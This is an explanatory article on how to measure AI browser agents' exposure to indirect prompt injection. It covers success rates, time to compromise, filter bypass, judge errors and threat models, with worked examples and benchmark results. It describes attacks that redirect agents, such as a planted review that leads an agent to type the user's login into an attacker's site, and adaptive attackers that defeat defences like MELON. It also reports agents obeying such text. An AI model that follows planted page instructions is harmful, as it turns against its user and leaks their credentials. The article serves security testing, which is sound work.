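# Measuring attack success rates and time to compromise for AI agents on hostile web pages

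## AI agents on the web, planted instructions and the three measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions such as clicking, typing or calling other software. A browser agent does this on the web. Some are built into a browser, as in Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and others, such as Claude in Chrome, run inside an ordinary browser. They read pages, follow links, fill in forms and buy things, often while logged in to the user's accounts.

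AI agents on the web read pages written by strangers. If someone plants an instruction on a page and the agent obeys it, the agent is working for that person instead of the user. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will find it. Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser.

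To learn how exposed an agent is, testers plant instructions themselves, usually on website copies they control, and record what the agent does. These tests produce three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test situations, in which the attack succeeds. The time to compromise is the effort an attacker puts in before the first success, measured in attempts, hours or money. The bypass rate is the share of attacks a given defence fails to stop.

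### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs in a loop. Google's documentation for Computer Use, its tool for building such agents, divides the loop into four steps. A program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The program performs the action in the browser, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with the next action. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of timing flaws in browser agents, the loop ends when the agent finishes the task, cannot continue or decides to stop.

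Some agents receive only screenshots of a page, others receive text extracted from it, and many receive both. The text comes either from the page's HTML (the markup behind it) or from its accessibility tree, a list of labelled buttons, links and passages that browsers keep for screen readers. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the agent receives the task, the page's address, its own previous action, the accessibility tree and a screenshot at every step, then picks from ten types of action.

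The page format an agent works from affects what an attacker can reach. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent using screenshots has to scroll to see the bottom of a page, whereas one using text may take in the off-screen parts at once. An agent using text can also take in text that no human visitor would notice. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing instructions in white text, which the agent can read but the user can't see.

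### Why page text can work as an order

The user's request and the contents of the page reach the model as one input. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces this kind of problem to the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers now prevent it by marking the field's contents as data, so the database engine never executes them.

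Language models have no such cure so far, which is why *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous. A model has no separate machinery for instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers train models to favor the user's instructions, but this only makes a model more likely to follow them and doesn't guarantee it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", because it holds the user's privileges and an outsider who lacks them can get it to use them.

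*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that a browser records where each document comes from and what each element can do, and that a plain paragraph inside an advertisement cannot submit a form or send a request. Converting the page into text or a picture for an agent discards most of this information. The advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both become words to the agent, which can press the button if the advertisement's words persuade it to.

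An attacker does not need to own or break into a website to plant instructions there. Iqbal cites a survey that found third-party content on 92% of pages. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists embedded frames and user reviews among the places where planted instructions can appear, and Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, describe an instruction buried in a long forum thread. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, base their whole benchmark on such an attacker, who can write posts and comments on copies of GitLab and Reddit but cannot change anything else.

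### One attack from page to outcome

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the price of a kettle at three online shops. Testers built all the websites in this example and made up the user's login. In a customer review on the third shop's site, a tester playing the attacker asks AI assistants to sign in on a different website before they report the price. That website only records what visitors type.

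The agent opens the first two shops and notes two prices. When it opens the third, its input includes the review as well as the price. A filter that scans incoming pages may flag the review and halt the agent. If the filter misses it, the model may still ignore the review and report three prices, as the user wanted, or it may open the other website and type in the user's name and password, which the testers then find in the log.

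In this example, comparing prices is the user task, getting the login typed into the wrong website is the attacker goal, and the review is the planted text. The filter is a safeguard, a protection that developers add around the model. The judge decides afterwards whether the attack succeeded. Here the judge is a simple rule that searches the log, but elsewhere it is a person or a second language model, such as the one that *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) uses to assess each run. A judge needs a threshold for success, since an agent may open the other website and then go no further.

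A scenario consists of a user task, a web environment and an attacker goal. An attempt is one run of the agent against one version of the planted text. Testers can make many attempts on a single scenario, and they report rates because a model's output varies from run to run, so the outcomes will vary even when the page stays the same.

Safeguards can stop an attack at several points. In Chrome, as Parker describes it, a classifier (a model that sorts content into safe and suspect) checks every page the agent views. A separate model checks each action the agent proposes, and it receives only a description of the action, so text on the page cannot influence it directly. The browser also asks the user before it signs in to a site with a stored password. The kettle review could get past the classifier and still fail because the user declines to confirm. Safeguards vary between products and with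 the settings of a single product. Google's Computer Use tool, for example, can scan screenshots for planted instructions, but only if the programmer turns the scan on. A success rate therefore applies to a particular model with particular safeguards switched on.

### The three measures on one set of runs

The table below gives invented results for five scenarios. The testers wrote four versions of the planted text for each scenario and ran the agent once against each, even when an earlier version had worked. "Stopped" means the filter caught the planted text. "Ignored" means the text got past the filter but the agent kept to the user's task. "Success" means the text got past the filter and the agent did what the attacker wanted.

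| Scenario | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Compare prices | stopped | ignored | success | ignored | 3 |
| B. Summarise a forum thread | success | stopped | success | ignored | 1 |
| C. Find a train time | stopped | stopped | ignored | stopped | more than 4 |
| D. Fill in a survey | stopped | ignored | stopped | success | 4 |
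| E. Check opening hours | stopped | stopped | stopped | ignored | more than 4 |

Four of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the per-attempt rate is 20%. The attacker got through at least once in three of the five scenarios (A, B and D), so the per-scenario rate at four attempts is 60%. Both are valid attack success rates, so a developer could truthfully publish 20% and a critic 60% for the same agent. The per-attempt rate is the chance that an attack picked at random from those in the test succeeds. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once, and it depends on the number of attempts. It would have been 20% with one or two attempts per scenario and 40% with three.

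Time to compromise uses the last column. The first success took one attempt in scenario B, three in A and four in D. In C and E, testing stopped after four unsuccessful attempts, so their values are known only to be more than 4. Statisticians call such values censored observations. The median of the five values (1, 3, 4, more than 4 and more than 4) is 4 attempts. Averaging only the three known values gives 2.7 attempts, which makes the agent look easier to compromise than it was because it leaves out the two scenarios in which all four attempts failed.

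Unlike the others, this measure also depends on the order of the attempts. If the testers had run the same four versions in reverse order, with the same outcomes, the median would have been 2 attempts instead of 4.

The bypass rate measures only the filter, which let through ten of the 20 attempts, or 50%. The agent obeyed four of those ten, or 40%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a per-attempt rate of 20%.

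So the same 20 runs yield 20%, 60%, 4 attempts and 50%.

Real data show the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was about 3% across all attempts and ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% for individual models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants broke all 13 models, which makes the success rate 100% when counted by model.

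Bypass and compromise rates can differ just as much. Iqbal tested a defence on 1,091 real webpages with planted attacks, and 12.8% of the attacks got through the part of the system that plans the agent's actions, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got through the defence could at most produce a request for the user's consent, so 12.8% is not the share of agents hijacked.

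### Why a rate against an adversary is different

A test of 20 runs on mock websites is meant to estimate a quantity outside the test, called the estimand. This could be the chance that the agent, in ordinary use, obeys text planted by a certain kind of attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among the enrolled patients is the estimate and the survival rate in the wider population of patients is the estimand.

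The comparison with medicine is limited because attackers, unlike diseases, deliberately look for weak spots. If an agent misreads the price on 1% of shop pages, a user who visits a hundred similar pages can expect about one wrong price. The pages do not change to exploit the agent's weaknesses, so a random sample of them is a fair guide to the next hundred. But if 1% of possible wordings of a planted instruction work, an attacker has every reason to find one of those and use nothing else. The average success rate over all wordings is then a poor guide to what users will meet.

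CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much the choice of attacks affects the measured success rate. In its tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, the strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some user tasks and trying them on others. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Any success rate therefore depends partly on the people or programs attacking, and a low one may only mean that they made little effort.

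Attackers also try again after they fail. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times without altering them, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% because the model's responses varied between attempts. A real attacker would also revise the attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that proposes a planted text, watches a simulated agent respond to it, and revises the text several times before settling on a final version. The attack program in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) likewise keeps revising until it reaches the attacker's goal or runs out of permitted rounds. For such attackers, the number of rounds to the first success is often more informative than the share of rounds that succeed, since one success may be all they need.

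A low attack success rate is less reassuring here than it would be elsewhere, because one web page can reach many agents. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards against an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks in response to the agent's behaviour. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic measured a success rate of 1.4% per attack, and wrote that even a rate of 1% "represents meaningful risk". If 10,000 agents visit a page containing a planted text with a 1% chance of success, the attacker can expect to hijack about 100 of them.

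## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Testers have to decide how far an agent must go before they count an attack as a success. The table lists five possible thresholds, from the mildest outcome to the most serious.

| Where the line falls | In the kettle example | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions the planted text | It tells the user that a review contains instructions | Finding out whether the agent noticed the text |
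| The agent departs from its task | It stops comparing prices | Measuring disruption to the user |
| The agent takes a first step for the attacker | It opens the other website | Measuring how easily page text redirects a model |
| The agent completes the attacker's goal | It types the login into that website | Estimating what an attacker can achieve against a product |
| The attack causes real harm | Someone uses the login to spend the user's money | Estimating losses |

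An agent mentioning the planted text is poor evidence that the attack succeeded, because an agent that warns its user has to mention it too. *BrowseSafe++* instructs the language model that judges its runs not to count quoting, describing or refusing the text as a successful attack.

Departure from the user's task is an unreliable sign of a successful attack, because an agent can drop a task out of confusion and a hijacked agent can still finish one. In one *BrowseSafe++* test, an agent made the change the attacker wanted, for example to a file, in 194 cases, and in 182 of them it also completed the user's task. A tester who counted only failed tasks would have missed 94% of those attacks. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would prefer that the agent do both, which *SIR* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, calls joint success.

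A threshold that counts an attack as successful once the agent takes a first step toward following the planted text can be generous or strict. *BrowseSafe++* counts an agent as having followed the text if it attempts a matching action, even if the action never runs, or if it adopts a tone that only the planted text asked for. Most people would not call a change of tone a security breach.

Even a rule that counts only completed attacks has to define completion. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, by two rules. The strict rule requires the agent to take the attacker's action with all the right details, while the relaxed rule also accepts wrong or missing details. If an agent sent the attacker the wrong sum, the attack would fail under the strict rule, though the user would still have lost money. In *VPI-Bench*,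 Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) also found agents that carried out half of an attack, such as uploading a file without then deleting it, which leaks the file even though the attacker's goal is incomplete.

Tests almost never measure actual harm, since the accounts and data are fake. The nearest substitute is to test whether the attacker achieves a goal that would do damage in real use. The choice of goal greatly affects the success rate. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tests attacker goals close to the user's own task. In its AgentDojo tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, first attempts succeeded 13.7% of the time when the goal was an incorrect result and 2.1% when it was a harmful one.

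### WASP and the gap between starting and finishing

WASP, the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, applies two of these criteria for success to the same runs. It has 21 attacker goals, 12 on its copy of GitLab (a site where programmers store and discuss code) and nine on its copy of Reddit. The goals include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner and changing the email address on an account. The team checked that each goal was achievable on the site, because earlier tests had often used goals that were impossible or harmless, such as printing a phrase.

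Each site has two easy user tasks, such as upvoting a post. Pairing them with the attacker goals gives 42 scenarios. Each scenario has two versions of the planted text, one in plain text and one built around a link, which makes 84 tests per agent.

The attacker can only post and comment, like any member of the site, and has no access to the agent's internals. But the test favors the attacker by starting the agent on the page with the planted text and, in the main results, by letting the attacker know what the user asked for. Without that knowledge, the share of tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to obey the planted text fell from 50% to 32%, and the share in which it finished the attacker's task fell from 3.6% to zero.

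WASP detects a first step by giving the agent's reasoning and actions to a language model, GPT-4o, which labels the agent as compromised, not compromised or refusing outright. An agent that is merely confused counts as not compromised. A program detects completion by checking the final state of the website, for example whether the project still exists. The table shows both rates, with and without a warning to the agent about instructions in web pages.

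| Agent's model and view of the page | Began, no warning | Finished, no warning | Began, with warning | Finished, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI o1, text | 85.7% | 16.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2), screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 51.2% | 2.4% |
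| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 50.0% | 3.6% |

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Each percentage is a share of 84 tests, so 1.2% is a single success. The models ran in different software, so the rows compare whole agents rather than models alone. OpenAI had trained o1 to give page text less authority than the user's request, yet o1 started following the attacker's instructions in a larger share of tests than any other model in the table.

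Which attack looks worse can depend on whether success means starting the attacker's task or finishing it. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the link format got the agent to start in 81% of tests but never led to a finished attack. The plain-text format got it to start in only 26%, but 7% of tests ended with the attacker's goal complete. A tester who recorded only first steps would have concentrated on links. The 7% is three tests out of 42, so it is weak evidence about Claude, but o1 showed the same reversal, with four finished attacks for links and ten for plain text.

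Evtimov and colleagues then labelled one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half of the cases, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and often it clicked on things that helped neither the attacker nor the user. In one run, the user wanted a comment on a GitLab issue. The agent followed the planted text and opened the account settings, but then lost track of the attacker's task, looked for the issue and could not find it again, so it completed neither task.

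### Does low completion only reflect incompetence?

Evtimov and colleagues use the term "security through incompetence" for cases where an agent fails to complete an attack because it isn't capable enough. If agents fail at attackers' tasks for the same reasons they fail at users' tasks, a low attack completion rate isn't evidence that they resist attacks, and the rate should rise as models improve.

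In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) planted text on copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site to test agents that control a whole computer. They ran each test three times and counted a success if any run succeeded. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the attacker's goal in 64% of tests and completed it in 43%. The gap was largest for goals that take many steps, such as stealing files, rather than one command, such as deleting a file. On the forum and the file-sharing site, the agent tried to steal files in about half the tests but never succeeded.

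Liao and colleagues also ran newer models on 50 tests in which earlier attacks had been especially successful, and sorted the outcomes by hand. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 25 of the 50 tests. In another 15, the model never found the page with the planted text, and in seven it tried to follow the text but failed. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely got lost or stuck, and attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time. Cao and colleagues found a similar change on a copy of BBC News, where GPT-4o began 95% of attacks and finished 49%, while GPT-5 began 100% and finished 96.5%.

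The trend did not continue with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on it succeeded in 25 of the same 50 tests, and in the other 25 it recognised the planted text as an attack and kept to the user's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same 50% attack success rate, but it avoided the other attacks mostly through clumsiness. As models gain skill, only recognising attacks is likely to keep protecting them.

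More recent results also suggest that incompetence is not the whole explanation, because more capable models completed fewer attacks. When *BrowseSafe++* let an attacker revise the planted text up to 64 times, attacks that required a change to files, messages or other data succeeded in 90% of cases against DeepSeek V3.1 and 59% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 29% against the more capable GPT-5.5 and 8% against Claude Sonnet 5, which is also more capable.

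The objection therefore applies to some agents and not others, and testers cannot tell which from the completion rate alone. They can find out by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent cannot change an email address when its own user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker is not evidence that it resists attacks. For such an agent, the first-step rate is a better guide than the completion rate to how a more skilful successor would behave.

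### Scoring reasoning, behaviour and outcome

An agent may also start to go along with an attack but not finish it because it reconsiders. To detect this, *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives every run three scores, based on whether the agent's initial reasoning accepts the attack, whether any of its actions was dangerous, and whether the attacker's goal came about.

Ying and colleagues built 330 test cases on six mock websites and ran nine models on each, for 2,970 runs. Their attacker is stronger than WASP's because it controls the page's layout and appearance as well as some of its text. Two of the six attack types come from a malicious user, so they are not indirect prompt injection.

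For instructions planted in page text, the attack success rate was on average 17 percentage points lower when judged by outcome than by reasoning. GLM-4.5V accepted the attack in 40% of cases and completed it in 17%. Aguvis, a model trained to operate screen interfaces, accepted it in 53% and completed it in none. In the run records, Ying and colleagues found that some agents made a plan or even began to act, then stopped when they reached a dangerous step.

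Fake pop-ups showed no such fall. GPT-5 scored 96.7% at all three stages, probably because a pop-up attack requires so little of the agent that it has no later chance to reconsider. Developers could use this difference when choosing safeguards, because a check just before a dangerous action has a better chance of stopping an attack that takes many steps than one that needs a single click.

The falls are less certain than they look because each score was measured differently. A language model scored the reasoning, people scored the actions, and records of the website's state determined the outcome score. The language model agreed with human experts in 85.5% of a sample of 200 cases, so its errors could account for part of a 17-point fall. The reasoning score also covers only the agent's first step, so it misses agents that resist the attack at first but comply later.

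### How judges err

The simplest way to decide whether an attack succeeded is to plant a trigger, such as a link or string with no purpose outside the attack, and check whether the agent uses it. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an attack succeeds if the attacker's string appears in the details of any action from a fixed list. But that list includes web searches, so an agent that looked up a suspicious address to check it would count as hijacked. Trigger checks also miss an agent that reveals a secret in wording the rule doesn't cover.

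Server logs are stronger evidence because they show what reached the attacker's website. WASP uses this kind of evidence for its data-theft goals. If the user's password is in the log, it has left the browser. An entry that shows only a visit is weaker evidence, since a security scanner that follows links would leave a similar one. Logs also omit requests that the browser blocked, so they understate how often the model followed the attacker's instructions.

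When an attacker wants to change something on a site, testers can check whether the site's final state matches that goal. Liao and colleagues prefer such checks because the result doesn't depend on the steps the agent took. But the checks cover only what the tester thought to look for. If the attacker wanted a project deleted and the agent made it public by mistake, a check for deletion records a failed attack.

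A language model acting as judge can read the whole record of a run and recognise an attempted attack that changed nothing. But Liao and colleagues point out that the record also contains the planted text, which can mislead the judge as well as the agent. Cao and colleagues had three models vote on each run. The majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent attempted the attack and 95% of the time on whether it completed the attack.

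Human judges can handle cases that no rule covers, but they are slow and they disagree. In Ying and colleagues' study, two people labelled the same tenth of the sampled runs. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. High agreement shows that they applied the definition consistently, although both could have made the same mistake.

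Testers can also combine judges. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition in which an attack had to pass every judge that applied to it. That rule removes many false successes but also rejects some real ones.

### Control pages

Agents open many links while they look for information, so a click on a planted link does not prove that the planted instruction caused it. To establish the cause, testers need to run the same user task on a control page, which is the same page without the attack.

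*BrowseSafe++* pairs each of its 38,675 attacked pages with a control, and its judge applies the same attacker goal to runs on both. *On Task, Off Track* counts an action toward success only if it matches the attacker's goal and was absent from the run without the attack.

One control run per page is not enough when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose an agent opens the planted link in 6 of 100 runs on the attacked page and in 4 of 100 on the control. The instruction accounts for about two percentage points, and even that difference may be due to chance. With only one run of each page, a click attributed to the attack would often have happened anyway.

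To test whether an attack makes the agent open a trigger link, the control page should keep the link and remove only the text telling the agent to open it. If testers remove the link too, the agent can't click it, so the control rate is always zero. For an outcome such as a changed email address, removing the whole planted passage works well, since the agent could still change the address without it.

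### Judge errors when success is rare

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two combine:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the real successes the judge catches, and the second is the failures it mistakes for successes. When attacks rarely work, nearly every run is a failure, so even a small FPR produces many false successes.

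A judge that works well on a weak agent can be nearly useless on a strong one, because false positives make up a larger share of the counted successes when real successes are rare. Suppose the true attack success rate is 0.5%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 attempts there are 50 real successes, of which the judge counts 45. It also counts about 100 of the 9,950 failures. The measured rate is therefore about 1.4%, almost three times the true rate, and about 69% of the counted successes are false. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate would be 45.5%, and only about 1% of the counted successes would be false.

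Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, a judge that labelled every attack a failure would be right 99.5% of the time but would find none of the successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. A similar bias can occur in practice. They cite a study of attacks on chatbots in which judges often mistook a harmless type of response from Claude 2.1 for a success, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

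If testers know both error rates, they can reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this correction recovers the true rate of 0.5%. But when the true rate is low, a small error in the FPR can badly distort the estimate. If the testers believed the FPR was 0.5% instead of 1%, they would estimate a true rate of about 1.1%, more than double the correct figure, and if they believed it was 1.5%, their estimate would be negative. Estimating such a small FPR precisely takes many labelled failures, since a sample of 200 would contain only two false successes on average.

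An easier way to estimate the false positive rate (FPR) is to use control pages, which contain no attack. Any success recorded on these pages is a false positive, so the measured success rate equals the FPR. This estimate may be too low for a language-model judge, because the hardest runs to judge are those in which the agent discusses the planted text but doesn't obey it, and these never occur on control pages.

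When successes are rare, the most practical remedy is for people to review every success the judge counts. In the example, they would read about 145 of the 10,000 records and remove the roughly 100 false successes. To find the five real successes the judge missed, they would also have to search the rejected runs.

### Runs that crash, time out or end in refusal

Some runs end without a clear result, and including or excluding them from the denominator can change the success rate as much as the judge does. In Liao and colleagues' test of 50 attacks, the 60% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 30 out of 50, which includes ten runs that ended suddenly and three that are missing from the list of outcomes. The 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 is 38 out of 46, which leaves out four runs.

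One way to handle unresolved runs is to count them first as failures and then as successes. This gives a success rate of 60% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% to 84% for Claude Opus 4.5. The second range lies inside the first, so these runs do not show which model is easier to attack, even though the published rates are 23 points apart.

Limits on run length also affect which attacks count as successful. Ying and colleagues stop each run after at most 20 steps. If success is judged by outcome, an agent that is halfway through the attacker's goal at that point counts as safe, so a tighter limit would make a slow agent look more secure.

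Sometimes the test works properly but the agent never reaches the planted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find the page in 15 of its 50 runs. Including those runs gives a success rate of 50%, and excluding them gives 25 out of 35, or 71%. The lower rate estimates how often the whole attack works, and the higher one estimates how often the agent obeys the text once it has read it. *On Task, Off Track* uses only the places that the agent reached. The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* instead divided successes by all conversations, including those that participants never submitted for judging, which lowers the rate.

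Refusals should count as failed attacks and stay in the denominator, since the attacker got nothing. Dropping them can distort the result, because agents do not refuse at random. When *BrowseSafe++* asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify pages as safe or suspect, the model refused on 42% of the attacked pages but only 18% of the clean ones. Its false alarm rate on clean pages was 6.5% with refusals excluded and 23.6% with each refusal counted as an alarm.

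A refusal can leave the user's task unfinished, and an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score. WASP therefore also records how many user tasks the agent completes while under attack. In one configuration, GPT-4o mini finished none of the attacks, the best possible score, but it completed only 30% of the user tasks, compared with 75% in another configuration.

Some runs stop because the agent asks a question and nobody is there to answer. In *Render Before Reading*, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default instructions. The researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off vaguely worded payments, so they told it to act without asking for clarification. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, also paused to ask for permission or to warn of a possible attack. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the agent paused while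 pursuing the attacker's goal, and measured a success rate of 7.6%. When they assumed a user who approves everything, the rate was 30.9%.

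## Specifying the attacker and choosing the attacks

An attack success rate depends partly on the attacker, so testers need to describe the attacker before they write any attacks. This description, called a threat model, should state which parts of a page the attacker can change, what they know about the agent and its safeguards, what they can observe after each attempt, and how much effort they can put in.

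In the kettle example, the attacker can post customer reviews on one shop's website. They know that some shoppers use AI agents, but not which agents or what the users asked for. From their own website's log, they can see when an attack works, but not why one fails. They can keep posting until the shop closes their account. If the testers let the same person practise on a private copy of the agent, they would be measuring a much more dangerous attacker.

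### Which parts of the page the attacker controls

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a test of shopping agents on a working copy of an online store. The attacker can write reviews, set their star ratings and edit sellers' product details, as ordinary customers and sellers can, but cannot tamper with the store's software, the agent's standing instructions or the browser. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran attacks that rewrote the user's own request. Those succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs, depending on the agent, while attacks planted in the store succeeded in 42% to 69%, so an average over both kinds would not give the success rate of either attacker.

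Attackers with more direct access don't always succeed more often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and attacks hidden in outside content 27.1%. The two groups of attacks had different mixes of goals, so access may not fully explain the gap.

An attack's success also depends on where the text is planted on a site. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted text on copies of six popular sites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's link or button. On the copy of LinkedIn, the user asked the agent to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. Text in the candidate's "About" section succeeded 52% of the time against three open-source models, compared with 4% for text in an unrelated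 post. A dishonest candidate can edit the "About" section, but a stranger can only write a post, which the agent may not read.

An attack's success can also depend on whether the attacker controls small details of the page. Wang and colleagues took a malicious review from StakeBench and changed only its star rating. The attack worked on agents using GPT-5 in 56% of runs when the rating matched the review's negative tone, but in only 19% when it contradicted the text. With agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, it worked in 86% of runs with either rating. Reviewers normally choose their own ratings, so 56% is the realistic figure for GPT-5.

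Testers sometimes help the attacker without meaning to. In one StakeBench experiment, an attack succeeded in 71% of runs when the agent started from the store's front page and in 97% when it started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to runs that went wrong before the agent reached the text.

### What the attacker knows and can observe

An attacker who knows what the user asked for can write text that fits the task. WASP's attack success rates against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described above, fell when Evtimov and colleagues removed this knowledge. Korgul and colleagues added it to generic attacks on two tasks by changing up to a fifth of the wording to mention the task. Across six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 of 210 runs on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 of 210 on a food-delivery task.

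Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. They also chose the two tasks for being especially vulnerable, yet the untailored attacks succeeded only 3% and 7% of the time on them, against 25% across the whole benchmark, which left unusual room for improvement. Tailoring didn't help in every case, since the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 on the food-delivery task fell slightly, from 23% to 20%.

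Knowing the safeguards also helps an attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the action as caused by planted text. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it.

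Security testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention that Nasr and colleagues trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The assumption is cautious but fair for a browser agent that anyone can install and study. If a test keeps the defence secret from the attacker, the protection it measures may last only until someone works out the design.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers by the feedback they get: some can inspect the model's internal workings, some can see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and some see only the final output. Someone who plants text on a public page often gets less feedback than any of these, because the agent replies to its user and not to them. But they can test the attack beforehand. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the agent on their own computer and reads the traffic between the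 agent and its language model. Once the attack is ready, planting it takes only an ordinary user account.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much feedback helps an attacker. In its benchmark, one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving a paper it should reject. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, and the models exchange only text, with no browser or tools. The attacker has up to 15 attempts, and the defender starts each one with no memory of earlier attempts.

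In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could read its earlier attempts and the defender's replies with one that could not. The attacker that could read them won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. Both had 15 attempts per contest, so the number of attempts cannot explain the difference.

Memory helps the defender too. In another experiment, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests against defenders with no memory and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered earlier attempts. A defender without memory is usually the better model when the attack is text on a public page, since each new visitor's agent sees the page for the first time.

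### How long the attacker tries, and who the attacker is

With only one attempt per contest, Jain and colleagues' attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded in 1% of contests against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 attempts the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. They were still climbing at that point, so the limit of 15, which Jain and colleagues set to save computing costs, partly determined the result. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, slightly higher than the full paper's.)

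These figures average over three attacking models, the same three that served as defenders. The table shows the results for each attacker separately. Each percentage is a share of 105 contests, five in each scenario.

| Attacking model | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
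| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

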